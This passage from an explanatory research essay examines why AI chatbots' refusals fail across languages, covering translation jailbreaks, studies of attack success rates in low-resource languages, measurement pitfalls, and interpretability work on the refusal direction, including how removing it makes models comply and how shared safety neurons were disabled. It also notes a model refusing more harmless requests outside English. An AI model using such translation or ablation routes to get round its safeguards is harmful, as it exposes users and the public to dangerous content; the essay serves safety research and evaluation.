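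The company behind SimSimi could have changed how the bot learned, for example by adopting Pandorabots' rule of human approval. The same rule can apply in every language, but somebody still has to read the replies. SimSimi has served users in 81 languages, so fixing the shared part of the bot would have closed the gap only if the company also paid for reviewers in all of them, including people who recognize local insults and the names of local politicians.

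This evidence is limited to three countries where SimSimi caused a scandal, and no one seems to have tested the chatbot systematically elsewhere. It may have worked acceptably in dozens of languages. The company may also have improved its safeguards between 2012 and 2017 without preventing a different kind of abuse by a younger group of users.

SimSimi now has what it calls a universal content policy, meant to cover every language, region and era. Users can report abusive replies, and the company applies the same policy to suspicious sentences. According to SimSimi's release notes, a later update added a warning to the screen where users teach the bot. The app is available in Brazil again, with an age rating of 18. Some Portuguese reviews on its App Store page complain that it is boring without the swearing, which suggests that something changed, but a few complaints can't show how much abuse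 remains. The company warns that it can't guarantee perfect safety.

### The weakest copy

Unlike most of SimSimi's victims, an attacker who wants something from a chatbot can often choose which copy to use. Average safety across all copies is therefore misleading, because the attacker can pick a less safe one.

Suppose a chatbot works in ten languages. In nine of them it gives harmful answers to 1 percent of harmful requests, and in the tenth to 30 percent. The average attack success rate is 3.9 percent, but an attacker who is free to choose will use the tenth language and succeed 30 percent of the time. Improving the other nine languages lowers the average without making any difference to this attacker:

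| Situation | Average over ten languages | Rate for an attacker who chooses the weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 3.9% | 30% |
| First nine languages improved from 1% to 0% | 3.0% | 30% |
| Tenth language improved from 30% to 10% | 1.9% | 10% |

An attacker who doesn't know which language is weakest can send the same request in all ten. If failures in different languages are independent, at least one answer will be harmful about 36 percent of the time. The main drawback for the attacker is that the company has ten chances to notice.

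Real models can be much easier to attack in some languages than in others. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), one published attack got harmful answers from GPT-4o for 5 percent of requests in Turkish and 82 percent in Bengali, with an average of 28 percent over ten languages. The same attack never worked on Claude Sonnet 4 in English but succeeded 47.5 percent of the time in Swahili. Both models are now old. Without the attack, neither gave harmful answers to more than 8 percent of requests in any language, so the choice of language mattered mostly when combined with another method. Bengali was the weakest language for GPT-4o but one of the stronger ones for Claude, at 13 percent, so an attacker can't assume that a language that worked on one chatbot will work on the next.

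The weakest copy could be one that another company runs, such as a model that a firm in Kenya has retrained on Swahili. If that firm offers it to the public, people anywhere can write to it, perhaps even in English, and the original company's average won't include it.

How much the weakest copy matters depends on the kind of harm. The argument works well for dangerous information, because someone who wants a recipe for poison gas can get it in Swahili, translate it into English and use it anywhere. A single weak copy therefore endangers people who have never heard of it. But the answer has to be correct, and detailed enough to remain usable after translation. A model that writes poor Swahili may produce an answer that a judge counts as harmful but nobody could use. The 30 percent in the example is therefore probably an upper limit on the attacker's chance of getting a usable answer from one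 try in that language.

The argument is much weaker for bad advice to someone in a crisis. A person who is thinking about suicide writes in their own language and doesn't look for the one with the worst safeguards. Suppose 10,000 people ask the chatbot for help and 100 of them write in the tenth language. At the same failure rates as before, about 30 of those 100 get a harmful answer, compared with 99 of the 9,900 others. Most of the harm is then in the nine better languages because more people use them. Speakers of the tenth language still face thirty times the risk, but the overall figure of 1.3 percent doesn't show this difference. A company should still look at each language separately, but here the reason is that it owes each group of users a safe product, not that everyone is exposed to the worst copy.

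Insults, like crisis advice, mostly do harm in the version that the affected people use. A bully who wants to hurt a child in Ireland needs an insult that the child or the child's classmates will see and understand, so one in Thai is no use. SimSimi's English insults about Thai politicians were an exception, because readers in Thailand and elsewhere could understand them. Someone who only wants to embarrass the company can use whichever version most easily produces insults and post a screenshot.

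### How often users switch languages to get round a refusal

The weakest-copy argument is about what an attacker could do. Researchers routinely switch languages to test models, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to count how often real users switch after a refusal. The closest studies measure related things.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used logs from 15 models to study what users do after a refusal. Models sometimes refuse a request and sometimes answer a nearly identical one, so Kireyev could compare users who were refused with users who got an answer to much the same request. For about half of the models with precise estimates, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message in that conversation. For the rest, there was no clear effect.

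Some users persist after a refusal. In one group of GPT-3.5-turbo conversations that Kireyev studied, all of which began with risky requests, 78 percent of the written follow-ups to a refusal repeated or escalated the request. About 17 percent used typical jailbreak tactics, compared with 5 percent of follow-ups to an answer. Kireyev attributes this to unusually persistent users, so the figures are probably too high for the general public. All of the conversations began in English, and Kireyev did not count how often users switched languages.

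The same users had an easier option than translating. Forty-one percent of the messages they sent after a refusal were empty, which made the model try again, and it often gave the content it had just refused. Most people presumably try the easiest method first. But switching languages may be almost as easy for a bilingual user, and current chatbots may refuse repeated requests more consistently.

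Common research practices help explain why nobody knows how often users switch languages after a refusal. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started from WildChat, a public collection of about 1.04 million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The researchers kept only the 478,498 conversations in English, then removed immediate refusals and conversations that WildChat had labeled adversarial. This was sensible for a study of ordinary failures, but it removed nearly all the conversations that could contain such a switch.

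Refusals are also rare. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that they made up around 2.5 percent of sampled replies in LMSYS, another public collection, and fewer than 1 percent in WildChat. If 3 percent of refused users then changed language, a million replies would include about 750 such cases in LMSYS and fewer than 300 in WildChat.

Researchers could use the WildChat conversations, more than half of which are not in English, to make a rough estimate of how often users repeat a refused request in another language. They could check whether the user's next message after each refusal did this, and compare the rate with how often people switch languages after getting an answer. The comparison is necessary because many multilingual users switch anyway. The result would describe people who used ChatGPT two or three years ago, so a current figure would have to come from the companies'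 own logs.

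## How well refusals carry over from English to other languages

Switching languages helps an attacker only if the chatbot refuses harmful requests less reliably in the second language. If a safety fix also enables the chatbot to recognize harmful requests in other languages, a request it refuses in English is one it should refuse in Swahili too.

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) reported that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages raised the share that got past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1 percent to 79 percent. The same year, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Yue Deng and colleagues released MultiJail, a set of translated harmful requests, and found that requests in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to elicit harmful content as those in high-resource languages.

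MultiJail, a test set that researchers still use, has 315 English requests covering 18 categories of harm, each with a version in nine other languages, from Chinese and Italian to Swahili and Javanese. Newer commercial models do much better on requests of this kind. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* translated the MultiJail requests into Afrikaans, Swahili, isiZulu and isiXhosa, kept the 47 with the best translations, and sent them to seven models from 2024 and 2025. Only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers more than 10 percent of the time in any language, with 17.4 percent in isiZulu and 13.0 percent in Swahili. Every model did best in English, but with so few requests, the differences between languages for any one model could be due to chance.

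Small open models look far worse, at least when measured by refusals. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested four of them on 100 requests in English and in Somali. Llama-3.1-8B refused all 100 in English but only 7 in Somali. Gemma-2-9B, the best of the four, refused all 100 in English and 60 in Somali.

Many of the Somali replies may have been muddled or useless rather than harmful. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* reports an attack success rate of only 9.3 percent for the same Llama model outside English. However, that test used different requests and languages, and the small classifier that judged the replies may have missed a lot of harm.

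Chatbots also fail in languages with plenty of training text. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a joint exercise by government testers, tried two open models in ten languages and had people check the answers. Japanese and Korean were among the worst languages for jailbreaks, along with Swahili. In each of these three languages, at least one model gave acceptable replies only about half the time. In one test by Neuwinger and colleagues, an Olmo model's failure rate was 47.9 percent in Czech but 6.5 percent in Amharic, which has much less training text. The model may not have understood Amharic well enough to help.

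### Ten models in 79 languages

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, October 2026), the widest of the recent tests, evaluated ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Its conditional bypass rate is the share of requests a model handled safely in English that it answered harmfully in another language. The rate excludes requests the model would have answered in English anyway, since an attacker has no need to translate those.

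The models' average rates ranged from 21.9 to 44.4 percent, so even the model with the lowest average gave harmful answers to more than a fifth of the translated requests it had handled safely in English. The second premise therefore does not hold as a general rule for these models.

*The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), by Welo Data, a company that sells multilingual data and testing to AI developers, gives some details of the study's design. It appears to describe an earlier version of the study, so its figures may differ from the final ones. The requests came from five existing collections, including MultiJail, and some were merely controversial or harmless. Commercial software translated them, people checked samples of the translations, and an automated grader judged 210,000 answers, about 266 for each model in each language.

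Welo Data's *Security and Compliance* page lists Fernando Migone as vice president of research and innovation. The company has a commercial interest in finding large gaps, and its article ends by offering to test readers' models. But Migone reports two problems that considerably weaken the study's results, one with the translations and one with the ranking of the models.

The failures were concentrated in some language families, and the pattern was broadly the same for all ten models. In the earlier version, the worst families were Niger-Congo, which includes Swahili and Yoruba, and Nilo-Saharan, which is spoken mostly in central and eastern Africa. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60 to 90 percent higher in these families than in low-resource Indo-European languages. If the Indo-European rate were 30 percent, theirs would be about 41 to 45 percent. Safety also fell for kinds of harm that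 models handle well in English. According to Welo Data (2025), unsafe answers about hate and discrimination rose from below 10 percent in English to between 40 and 50 percent in several low-resource languages.

Garbled translations may account for part of the pattern. Translation software tends to work worst in languages with little available text, which are also the languages where one would expect a chatbot's refusals to be weakest. If the software turns a request into nonsense, the answer reflects the software more than the chatbot. Migone found that the ranking of language families from safest to least safe was linked to where translation failed, so the study can't show how much of the ranking is due to the chatbots.

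The differences between models are firmer evidence, since they remained after every check Migone applied. This makes sense if all the models received the same translations, as they did in the earlier version, because a bad translation could make every model do poorly in a language but wouldn't easily explain why one does much better than another.

Researchers can reduce this problem by checking each translation. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) used a separate language model to audit 296 translated requests in each of four low-resource languages. The harmful intent survived in 93.6 to 100 percent of them, depending on the language. For Igbo and Swahili, the paper also reported results for only the requests that three different judges had accepted. The same procedure would be harder to trust in 78 languages, because the auditing model may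 read some of them badly.

The ranking of the models is also unreliable. Migone used the same answers to calculate the conditional rate in three ways that should estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank.

For example, suppose two models get the same requests. In English, both handle 700 easy requests safely, and Model A also handles 250 harder ones on which Model B fails. In a second language, Model A fails on 20 percent of the easy requests and 60 percent of the harder ones, while Model B fails on 25 percent of the easy ones.

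| Requests included | Model A's conditional rate | Model B's conditional rate |
|---|---|---|
| Those that the model itself handled safely in English | 290 of 950 (30.5%) | 175 of 700 (25.0%) |
| Those that both models handled safely in English | 140 of 700 (20.0%) | 175 of 700 (25.0%) |

Model B looks safer in the first row only because the harder requests, which it had already failed on in English, no longer count against it. A company choosing a model for Kenya shouldn't rely on such a ranking without knowing which requests it includes.

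### What the conditional rate leaves out

The conditional rate also needs careful interpretation when there is only one model. Suppose a chatbot gets the same 1,000 harmful requests in English and in another language, L. It handles 900 safely in English but fails on 270 of those in L. Of the 100 it fails on in English, it handles 60 safely in L.

| | Safe in L | Harmful in L | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
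| Safe in English | 630 | 270 | 900 |
| Harmful in English | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

The conditional bypass rate is 270 out of 900, or 30 percent. The raw failure rates are 10 percent in English and 31 percent in L. L is less safe here by both measures, but the conditional rate uses only the first row, so the 60 requests that the chatbot handled better in L don't affect it.

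Now suppose the chatbot fails on 10 percent of requests in each language, independently. It again handles 900 requests safely in English, and 90 of those fail in L. The conditional rate is 10 percent, even though the chatbot is equally safe in both languages. The measure leaves out another 90 requests that fail in English but not in L.

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so even in English the same request can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. A fair test therefore needs an English-to-English baseline, which researchers would get by sending every request in English twice and counting how many of those handled safely the first time failed the second time. If the English failures in the example are purely random, the baseline is 10 percent as well, and translation gives the attacker no advantage over asking again in English.

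If the chatbot instead fails on the same 100 English requests every time, the baseline is zero. Translation then makes it answer 90 requests that it always refuses in English, although it is no less safe in L overall.

If each try is independent of the last, the baseline can't be higher than the raw failure rate in English, because the requests a chatbot has just handled safely are, on average, the ones it handles more reliably. For a chatbot that fails on 5 percent of requests in English, random variation could therefore explain at most 5 points of a 30 percent conditional rate. The missing baseline matters most for models that already do badly in English. It matters little for the small Llama test, because the model gave no unsafe answers in English, so the raw and conditional rates are the same.

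The conditional rate also can't show that a language is safer than English, because it can't fall below zero. If the chatbot fails at random on 10 percent of requests in English and 5 percent in L, L has half as many failures. The conditional rate would still be 5 percent, which looks like a small weakness in L.

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* uses a simple difference between the two attack success rates, which can be negative. The paper warns that a negative value can mean either better safety or poor comprehension, so it also measures how many requests the model understood.

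The better measure depends on whose risk is in question. The conditional rate helps show whether an attacker can get around an English refusal by translating the request, as long as there is a baseline for asking again. The raw failure rate is more useful for people who write only in L, because what the chatbot would have done in English doesn't affect them.

### Ten languages and 1.9 million answers

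*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) uses both raw failure rates and a more elaborate statistical model. It covers GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models in the ten MultiJail languages. The researchers ran 16 models under up to four settings that control how random the answers are, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in every language, and GPT-5.2 graded the roughly 1.9 million answers.

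The statistical model comes from the design of exams, where a pupil's chance of answering a question correctly depends on both the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the chatbots are the pupils, the harmful requests are the questions, and a safe answer is a correct one. The researchers estimated four main quantities:

- θ (theta) is the model's general robustness.
- β (beta) is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
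- γ (gamma) is how much harder the language makes requests in general.
- τ (tau) is the additional gap for one particular request in one particular language.

The formula for the probability of a safe answer is:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50 percent. The term α (alpha) describes how sharply a request separates safer models from less safe ones, and δ (delta) is how much better or worse a model does in that language than its English level would suggest. In English, γ, τ and δ are all zero.

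For example, let α be 1, δ be 0, θ be 2 and β be 0. The probability of a safe answer in English is then σ(2), or 88 percent. If γ is 0.5 in Swahili, the probability in Swahili falls to σ(1.5), or 82 percent. If one request also has a τ of 3, the probability of a safe answer to it falls to σ(−1.5), or 18 percent. Anyone who sent that request in Swahili would usually get a harmful answer, but the average over 315 requests would fall by only about 0.2 percentage points.

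Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations had their highest failure rate in English. Twenty of those 22 come from only five models, as they include all 16 configurations of the four Grok models and all four of one DeepSeek model. When the researchers used each of the 16 models only once, 6 were least safe in English, about the same proportion. The GPT models mostly followed the expected pattern, often with their highest failure rates in Swahili or Javanese.

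Grok had by far the largest reversal. Its configurations gave harmful answers to 22.0 percent of requests in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. For the half of those configurations that answered without reasoning first, the rates were 35.4 and 18.8 percent. DeepSeek's reversal matters much less, because its failure rate over all ten languages was only about 3 percent.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok only seemed safer in other languages because it didn't understand them. They used another model to look for replies that showed incomprehension, such as a request for a translation, and it flagged 2.2 percent of replies. Without those replies, Grok's failure rate in English was still 6 to 9 percentage points higher than in Bengali, Swahili or Javanese. But the check counted every refusal of a harmful request as genuine, so it would miss a model that refuses requests it doesn't fully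 understand.

Some models refuse more readily outside English. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two small open models in English and eleven other languages. One refused harmful requests at about the same rate in every language, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.4 percent in English to between 13.0 and 23.7 percent in the other languages. Zhang and colleagues didn't pair their harmful requests with harmless ones, so Grok may detect harm better in Bengali, or it may just refuse more of everything.

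The reversal also appeared when the researchers repeated the test with XSafety, a different set of requests from MultiJail. Again, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, but the group included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer from Grok. Whether English is a model's weakest language seems to depend on what people ask it, so a company can't find out by testing only one set of requests.

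The choice of judge matters too, though less for Grok than for the other models. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge on a sample raised the failure rate of one GPT-4o mini configuration from 6.6 to 9.7 percent. A shift that large could easily reorder several models, but it is much smaller than the gap of almost 17 points between English and Bengali in Grok's non-reasoning configurations.

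Native speakers rated 945 of MultiJail's translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 noticeably flawed. One Bengali translation changed hot-wiring a car to warming it, and one Chinese translation changed drugging someone's drink to secretly drinking it. Translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in τ, but a few bad translations produced some of the most extreme values.

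The hot-wiring request accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the largest gaps cluster in physical crimes, with theft at the top. Among the 100 largest gaps, the 18 for theft have an average τ of 4.02, but without those seven the average would be about 2.1, no higher than the average for discrimination. The high average for theft therefore comes mostly from one phrase, while the result for weapons, 2.70, doesn't depend on it.

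Answers were also less consistent in low-resource languages. A model was more likely to refuse a request on some tries and answer it on others, so someone who tests each request only once may record a refusal when an attacker could get an answer by asking again.

The statistical model can compare languages on one scale only if some requests are about equally hard in all of them, and the researchers picked 40 for this purpose. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that the order of mathematics and general-knowledge questions from easiest to hardest was only moderately similar between languages, with average correlations just under 0.5. If the difficulty of harmful requests varies between languages in the same way, the estimates of γ and τ are less certain than they look. The English reversal is better supported because it also appears in the raw failure rates.

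### How far the two studies disagree

Migone found that refusals in English often fail to carry over to other languages, while Zhang and colleagues found that over a third of their configurations were least safe in English. Both can be true of the same model. Grok's non-reasoning configurations failed on 35.4 percent of requests in English and 18.8 percent in Bengali. If failures in the two languages were independent, these configurations would fail in Bengali on 18.8 percent of the requests they refused in English. That conditional bypass rate is not far below the lowest average in Migone's study, even though the configurations fail only about half as often in Bengali as in English.

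The choice of measure doesn't explain everything, however. The model with an average conditional rate of 21.9 percent could be less safe in English only if it failed on more than 18 percent of English requests. Otherwise, the bypasses alone would outnumber the English failures. For the model at 44.4 percent, the threshold is about 31 percent. In the May study, no configuration outside the Grok family failed on more than 12 percent of requests over all ten languages. Any of Migone's models with English failure rates that low must really have become less safe when requests were translated. Welo Data's account of the earlier version also supports this, with raw increases of up to 25 percentage points.

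A more likely reason for the remaining difference is the choice of languages. Migone tested 78 low-resource languages, while MultiJail has only three (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). Each of the three has tens of millions of speakers, and models were probably trained on more text in them than in most of the 78. The two studies also used different models, requests and graders, and Migone's translations may have been worse. Nobody can tell from the published figures how much each factor contributed.

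Zhang and colleagues have released data that would make it fairly easy to narrow down why Migone's figures are so high. The data include ten English answers to each request from every configuration, so someone could use them to calculate both the conditional bypass rates and the English-to-English baseline. If the conditional rates for the GPT and Gemini models were far below 20 percent, the languages, translations and requests would be more likely explanations than the measure itself.

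For now, a chatbot's refusal in English is weak evidence that it will refuse the same request in a low-resource language. Studies disagree less about this than about whether English is the safest language. English is usually safer than languages with very little text, but a company that tests only other languages could miss its chatbot's worst failures, because those could be in English.

### From general safety to a particular fix

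Both studies tested refusals at a single point in time, so neither compares results before and after a fix. Suppose a company uses English examples to teach its chatbot to refuse requests for a recipe for making poisonous gas from drain cleaner. A test afterwards finds that the chatbot refuses 98 percent of such requests in English and 70 percent in Swahili. That result alone doesn't show how much of the fix carried over. If the chatbot already refused 68 percent in Swahili before the fix, hardly any of it carried over, but if it refused only 20 percent, most of it did.

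The high refusal rate in English doesn't show that the fix worked even there, since the chatbot may have refused such requests before the fix. If the company also runs a filter, the refusals may come from that filter rather than from the part it repaired.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) compares refusal training in English alone with refusal training in several languages, in controlled experiments using a new dataset in 12 European languages. The training used pairs of better and worse answers to make the better ones more probable. English alone was not enough to make the models safe in the other languages, even for the same kinds of harm. Training in several languages could improve safety without lowering scores on a general knowledge test.

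This experiment most closely matches a company repairing a fault with only English examples, and its result counts against the second premise. The failure is also stronger evidence than one in a very rare language would be, because models are trained on a lot of text in most European languages. By contrast, the multilingual training by Neuwinger and colleagues helped even in languages it left out. The two results are compatible if a fix needs examples in a variety of languages but not in every one, though this is only a reasonable guess because the experiments used different data.

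Even these experiments taught models to refuse broad kinds of harm, whereas a company repairing a chatbot after a scandal often wants to fix one specific fault. Evidence about such repairs in other languages is scarce. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* reviewed published defenses against jailbreaks and found only one that its developers had tested in a language other than English.

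## Why a learned refusal reaches some languages and not others

A chatbot that refuses a request in English but answers it in Swahili may have understood the Swahili, because such answers can be fluent and to the point. To find the cause, researchers examine the numbers a model computes between reading a request and writing a reply. They can also change those numbers and see whether the reply changes, which gives better evidence about causes than testing only finished answers. Researchers can do this only with open-weight models, so the evidence comes mostly from small models, and the largest commercial chatbots may work differently.

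### The refusal direction

A language model processes a request in several dozen layers. Each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, and one can think of each list as a point in space. Requests that the model treats alike tend to produce points that lie close together. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that whether a model refuses a request depends largely on how far the request's points lie in one particular direction.

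Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, describe how to find that direction. They take the activations at the end of each request, average them over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, and subtract:

refusal direction = mean for harmful requests − mean for harmless requests

Harmful and harmless requests also differ in ways unrelated to refusal, such as subject and tone. The researchers therefore calculate the difference at every layer and at several positions, and keep the difference whose removal reduces refusals the most.

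Suppose a model had only two activations per request instead of thousands. Harmful English requests average (7, 5) and harmless ones (3, 2), so the refusal direction is the difference, (4, 3). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives (0.8, 0.6). A request's score is how far it lies in that direction, which is 0.8 times its first number plus 0.6 times its second. An average harmful request scores 8.6 and an average harmless one 3.6, so if the model refuses anything that scores 6 or more, it refuses the harmful request and answers the harmless one.

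Suppose users ask this model how to make poisonous gas from drain cleaner. The company then applies a fix that moves every request 1.5 further in the refusal direction.

| Request | Activations | Score | Score after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe, in English | (7, 4) | 8.0, refused | 9.5, refused |
| Recipe, in Swahili | (4, 3) | 5.0, answered | 6.5, refused |
| Recipe, in Yoruba | (2, 4) | 4.0, answered | 5.5, answered |
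| How to store drain cleaner safely, in English | (3, 4) | 4.8, answered | 6.3, refused |

The English request scores well above the refusal threshold, while its Swahili translation scores one point below it. The fix makes the model refuse the Swahili request but not the Yoruba one, and it also makes the model refuse a harmless English question. Real models have no sharp threshold, and a higher score only makes a refusal more likely.

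### One mechanism for many languages

Researchers can test whether the direction causes refusals by subtracting the part of a request's activations that lies along it. In the example, every score would fall to zero and the model would answer everything. Wang and colleagues calculated the direction from English requests, removed it from several open models, and sent them 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages. The models complied far more often in every language. Directions calculated from German, Chinese and Thai requests worked about as well. Removing any one of them made the models comply with roughly 90 percent or more of the requests in the other languages. If a model had a separate refusal mechanism for each language, removing the Thai direction would have left its German refusals intact.

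Adding the direction instead lowers compliance with harmful requests. With the English direction added, Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, complied with none of them in most languages. The exception was Yoruba, where compliance fell only from 58 to 28 percent.

According to Wang and colleagues, translated requests can still get through because harmful and harmless requests lie closer together in languages other than English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is higher when two groups are more clearly separated. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.24 in Thai. The Swahili request in the example has this problem because it lies in the right direction but not far enough along it.

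However, the silhouette score is a poor guide to how safe a model is in a given language. Llama scored 0.32 in Yoruba, higher than in German, yet it complied with 82.9 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5 percent in German. This is probably because the score measures separation in any direction, while only separation along the refusal direction helps a model refuse.

A related experiment suggests that models could refuse many of the harmful requests they answer. The researchers calculated the average difference between harmful requests that the model answered and those it refused. When they subtracted this difference from the requests it had answered, the model refused nearly all of them.

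These changes last only while someone is altering the activations. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, make the change permanent with a method they call rank-one safety injection. They calculate the direction from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and then change each table of weights that feeds into the activations:

new weights = old weights + α × (safety direction) × (average row of the old weights)

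The number α sets the strength of the change. For a typical request, the new weights add a small push in the safety direction, much like the fix in the example. The researchers measured refusals in English and Arabic before and after the change, using 550 harmful requests.

| Model | Arabic refusals before | After a fix from English examples | After a fix from Arabic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 34.6% | 77.8% | 50.9% |
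| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.8% | 86.7% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |

English examples worked at least as well in Arabic as Arabic examples did, and much better for Yi. The Arabic examples still raised Yi's English refusals from 81.3 to 100 percent. Yi's Arabic requests probably start further from the refusal threshold than its English ones, so the same push toward refusal leaves more of them short of it.

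The fix made most models only slightly less useful. Yi answered 97.7 percent of harmless requests afterwards, down from 99.6, and its score on a general knowledge test fell by half a point. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, went from answering 98.6 percent of harmless requests to 91.4 percent. The researchers report these results only for English, so the fix could have caused models to refuse more harmless requests in Arabic.

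### Shared neurons and pathways

A direction describes a model's activations but doesn't identify the parts of the model that produce them. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, searched for those parts in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in English and six other languages, including Chinese and Nepali. They used 802 harmful requests paired with refusals and 1,000 harmless requests paired with normal answers. For each neuron, here a single row or column of certain weight tables, they measured how much the model's output changed when they switched it off. A safety neuron ranks in the top 3 percent by this measure for harmful requests but not for harmless ones. A shared safety neuron meets this definition in both English and another language.

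In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used English and nine other languages to look for connections between neurons. They call two safety neurons in neighboring layers a safety pathway if the two tend to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing the first noticeably changes the second.

Both teams disabled the shared parts and, as a control, an equal number of random ones. The table shows average attack success rates in languages other than English on AdvBench-x, a translated set of harmful requests.

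| Parts disabled | Model | Before | Random parts disabled | Shared parts disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Qwen3-8B | 18.1% | 18.4% | 27.6% |
| Neurons | Llama-3.1-8B | 34.3% | 34.4% | 40.7% |
| Pathways | Qwen3-8B | 32.5% | 32.3% | 91.7% |
| Pathways | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.4% | 31.2% | 52.7% |

Disabling random parts served as a control, because disabling enough of a model will eventually break its refusals along with everything else. Disabling the random parts made hardly any difference, so the shared parts contribute to refusals outside English.

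It is less clear how much the shared safety neurons and pathways contribute. Zhang, Xie and colleagues describe the effect of disabling the shared neurons as comparable to that of disabling all the safety neurons. But disabling all of them raised the average attack success rate by 26 points in Qwen and 37 in Llama, compared with 9 and 6 points for the shared ones. Disabling all the safety pathways in Qwen raised the rate to 82.7 percent, which is lower than when only the shared ones were disabled, even though the full set includes them. The size of the increase therefore doesn't simply measure how much the disabled parts contribute. Miao and colleagues also disabled a neuron by setting it to its average for harmless requests, which makes the model process a harmful request partly as if it were harmless, so a large effect is less surprising.

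The two teams can't have found the same neurons, because one searched the model's attention components, which move information between words, and the other searched its feed-forward components, which process each position separately. The shared safety mechanism is therefore probably spread across more of the model than either team found. The papers aren't fully independent evidence, because they share two authors and use the same test sets.

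### Requests that don't reach the mechanism

The strongest evidence that refusals don't carry over easily between languages comes from *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied open models with 7 to 8 billion weights in four African languages, Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of English questions that a chatbot shouldn't answer, then rewrote each one to sound natural locally while keeping its harmful intent. For example, a localized version of the drain cleaner request might name a product that people buy in Accra.

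The researchers calculated the difference between harmful and harmless requests in each language, and measured how much of the English refusal direction it contained:

retained share = (English direction · local difference) ÷ (English direction · English direction)

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. In the example, the English direction is (4, 3), so the lower number is 16 + 9 = 25. If the Swahili difference is (1, 2), the upper number is 4 + 6 = 10 and the retained share is 40 percent. If the Hausa difference is (−3, 4), the upper number is zero, so the retained share is too. The model then separates harmful from harmless Hausa requests as widely as English ones, but at a right angle to the refusal direction, so the separation doesn't help it refuse.

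For the three models with published figures, the retained share was below 10 percent in all but one combination of model and language, and it was often negative. The exception was Llama in Swahili, which retained 27.3 percent for literal translations and 27.7 percent for localized ones. Native speakers who read the replies also found that Llama refused relatively well in Swahili.

The paper also reports the cosine between the local difference and the English direction, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Dividing the retained share by the cosine gives the length of the local difference relative to the English one. For Twi in Llama, the cosine is 0.12 and the retained share is 5.8 percent, so the Twi difference is nearly half as long as the English one. Llama therefore separates harmful from harmless Twi requests to some extent, though mostly in directions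 unrelated to refusing in English. Some of that separation could reflect differences in subject or style.

Within each language, literal and localized requests differed from the harmless average in nearly the same direction, with cosines of 0.95 to 0.996. Changing the language mattered far more than changing the cultural setting. Localized requests could still be more dangerous. The researchers measured both versions from the same harmless average, which makes them look more alike, and averaging over many requests can hide a few local expressions that easily get past the refusal.

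Oppong and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational. They measured activations but didn't change them, so they can't show that a low retained share causes the missing refusals. Poor understanding of the language could cause both. The models often repeated themselves in Twi and produced garbled script in Amharic. Tokenization, which cuts text into pieces for the model, splits Amharic into many fragments. But poor understanding can't explain every case. Mistral answered one harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, and its retained share for Swahili was negative.

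The researchers also estimated the probability that a model would begin with a standard refusal phrase. It was about 1 percent for both literal and localized requests. This estimate misses refusals that use unusual wording or an unexpected language, and the published comparison includes no English figure.

These results are compatible with a shared mechanism. When Wang and colleagues pushed requests in the refusal direction, models began to refuse, even in Yoruba. Oppong and colleagues measured how far requests move in that direction without a push, and in most cases they barely moved. A refusal mechanism can work in Yoruba or Hausa and still not be triggered when someone asks for a poison in those languages.

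### Repairs with English examples only

The easiest repair is to train a model on more refusals in English and hope they carry over to other languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested this on two Llama models whose refusal direction other developers had already removed, which makes the effect of new training easier to see. They compared English training with balanced training in all 12 languages of their dataset, testing both on requests left out of the training.

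| Attack success rate | Before | English training only | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B model, average | 67.9% | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| 70B model, Slovenian | 73.3% | 19.8% | 1.5% |
| 8B model, average | 59.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |

Most of the effect of training in English carried over to other languages. It eliminated more than 90 percent of the larger model's harmful answers on average, and in the smaller model it did slightly better than balanced training. However, it clearly fell short for the larger model in Slovenian.

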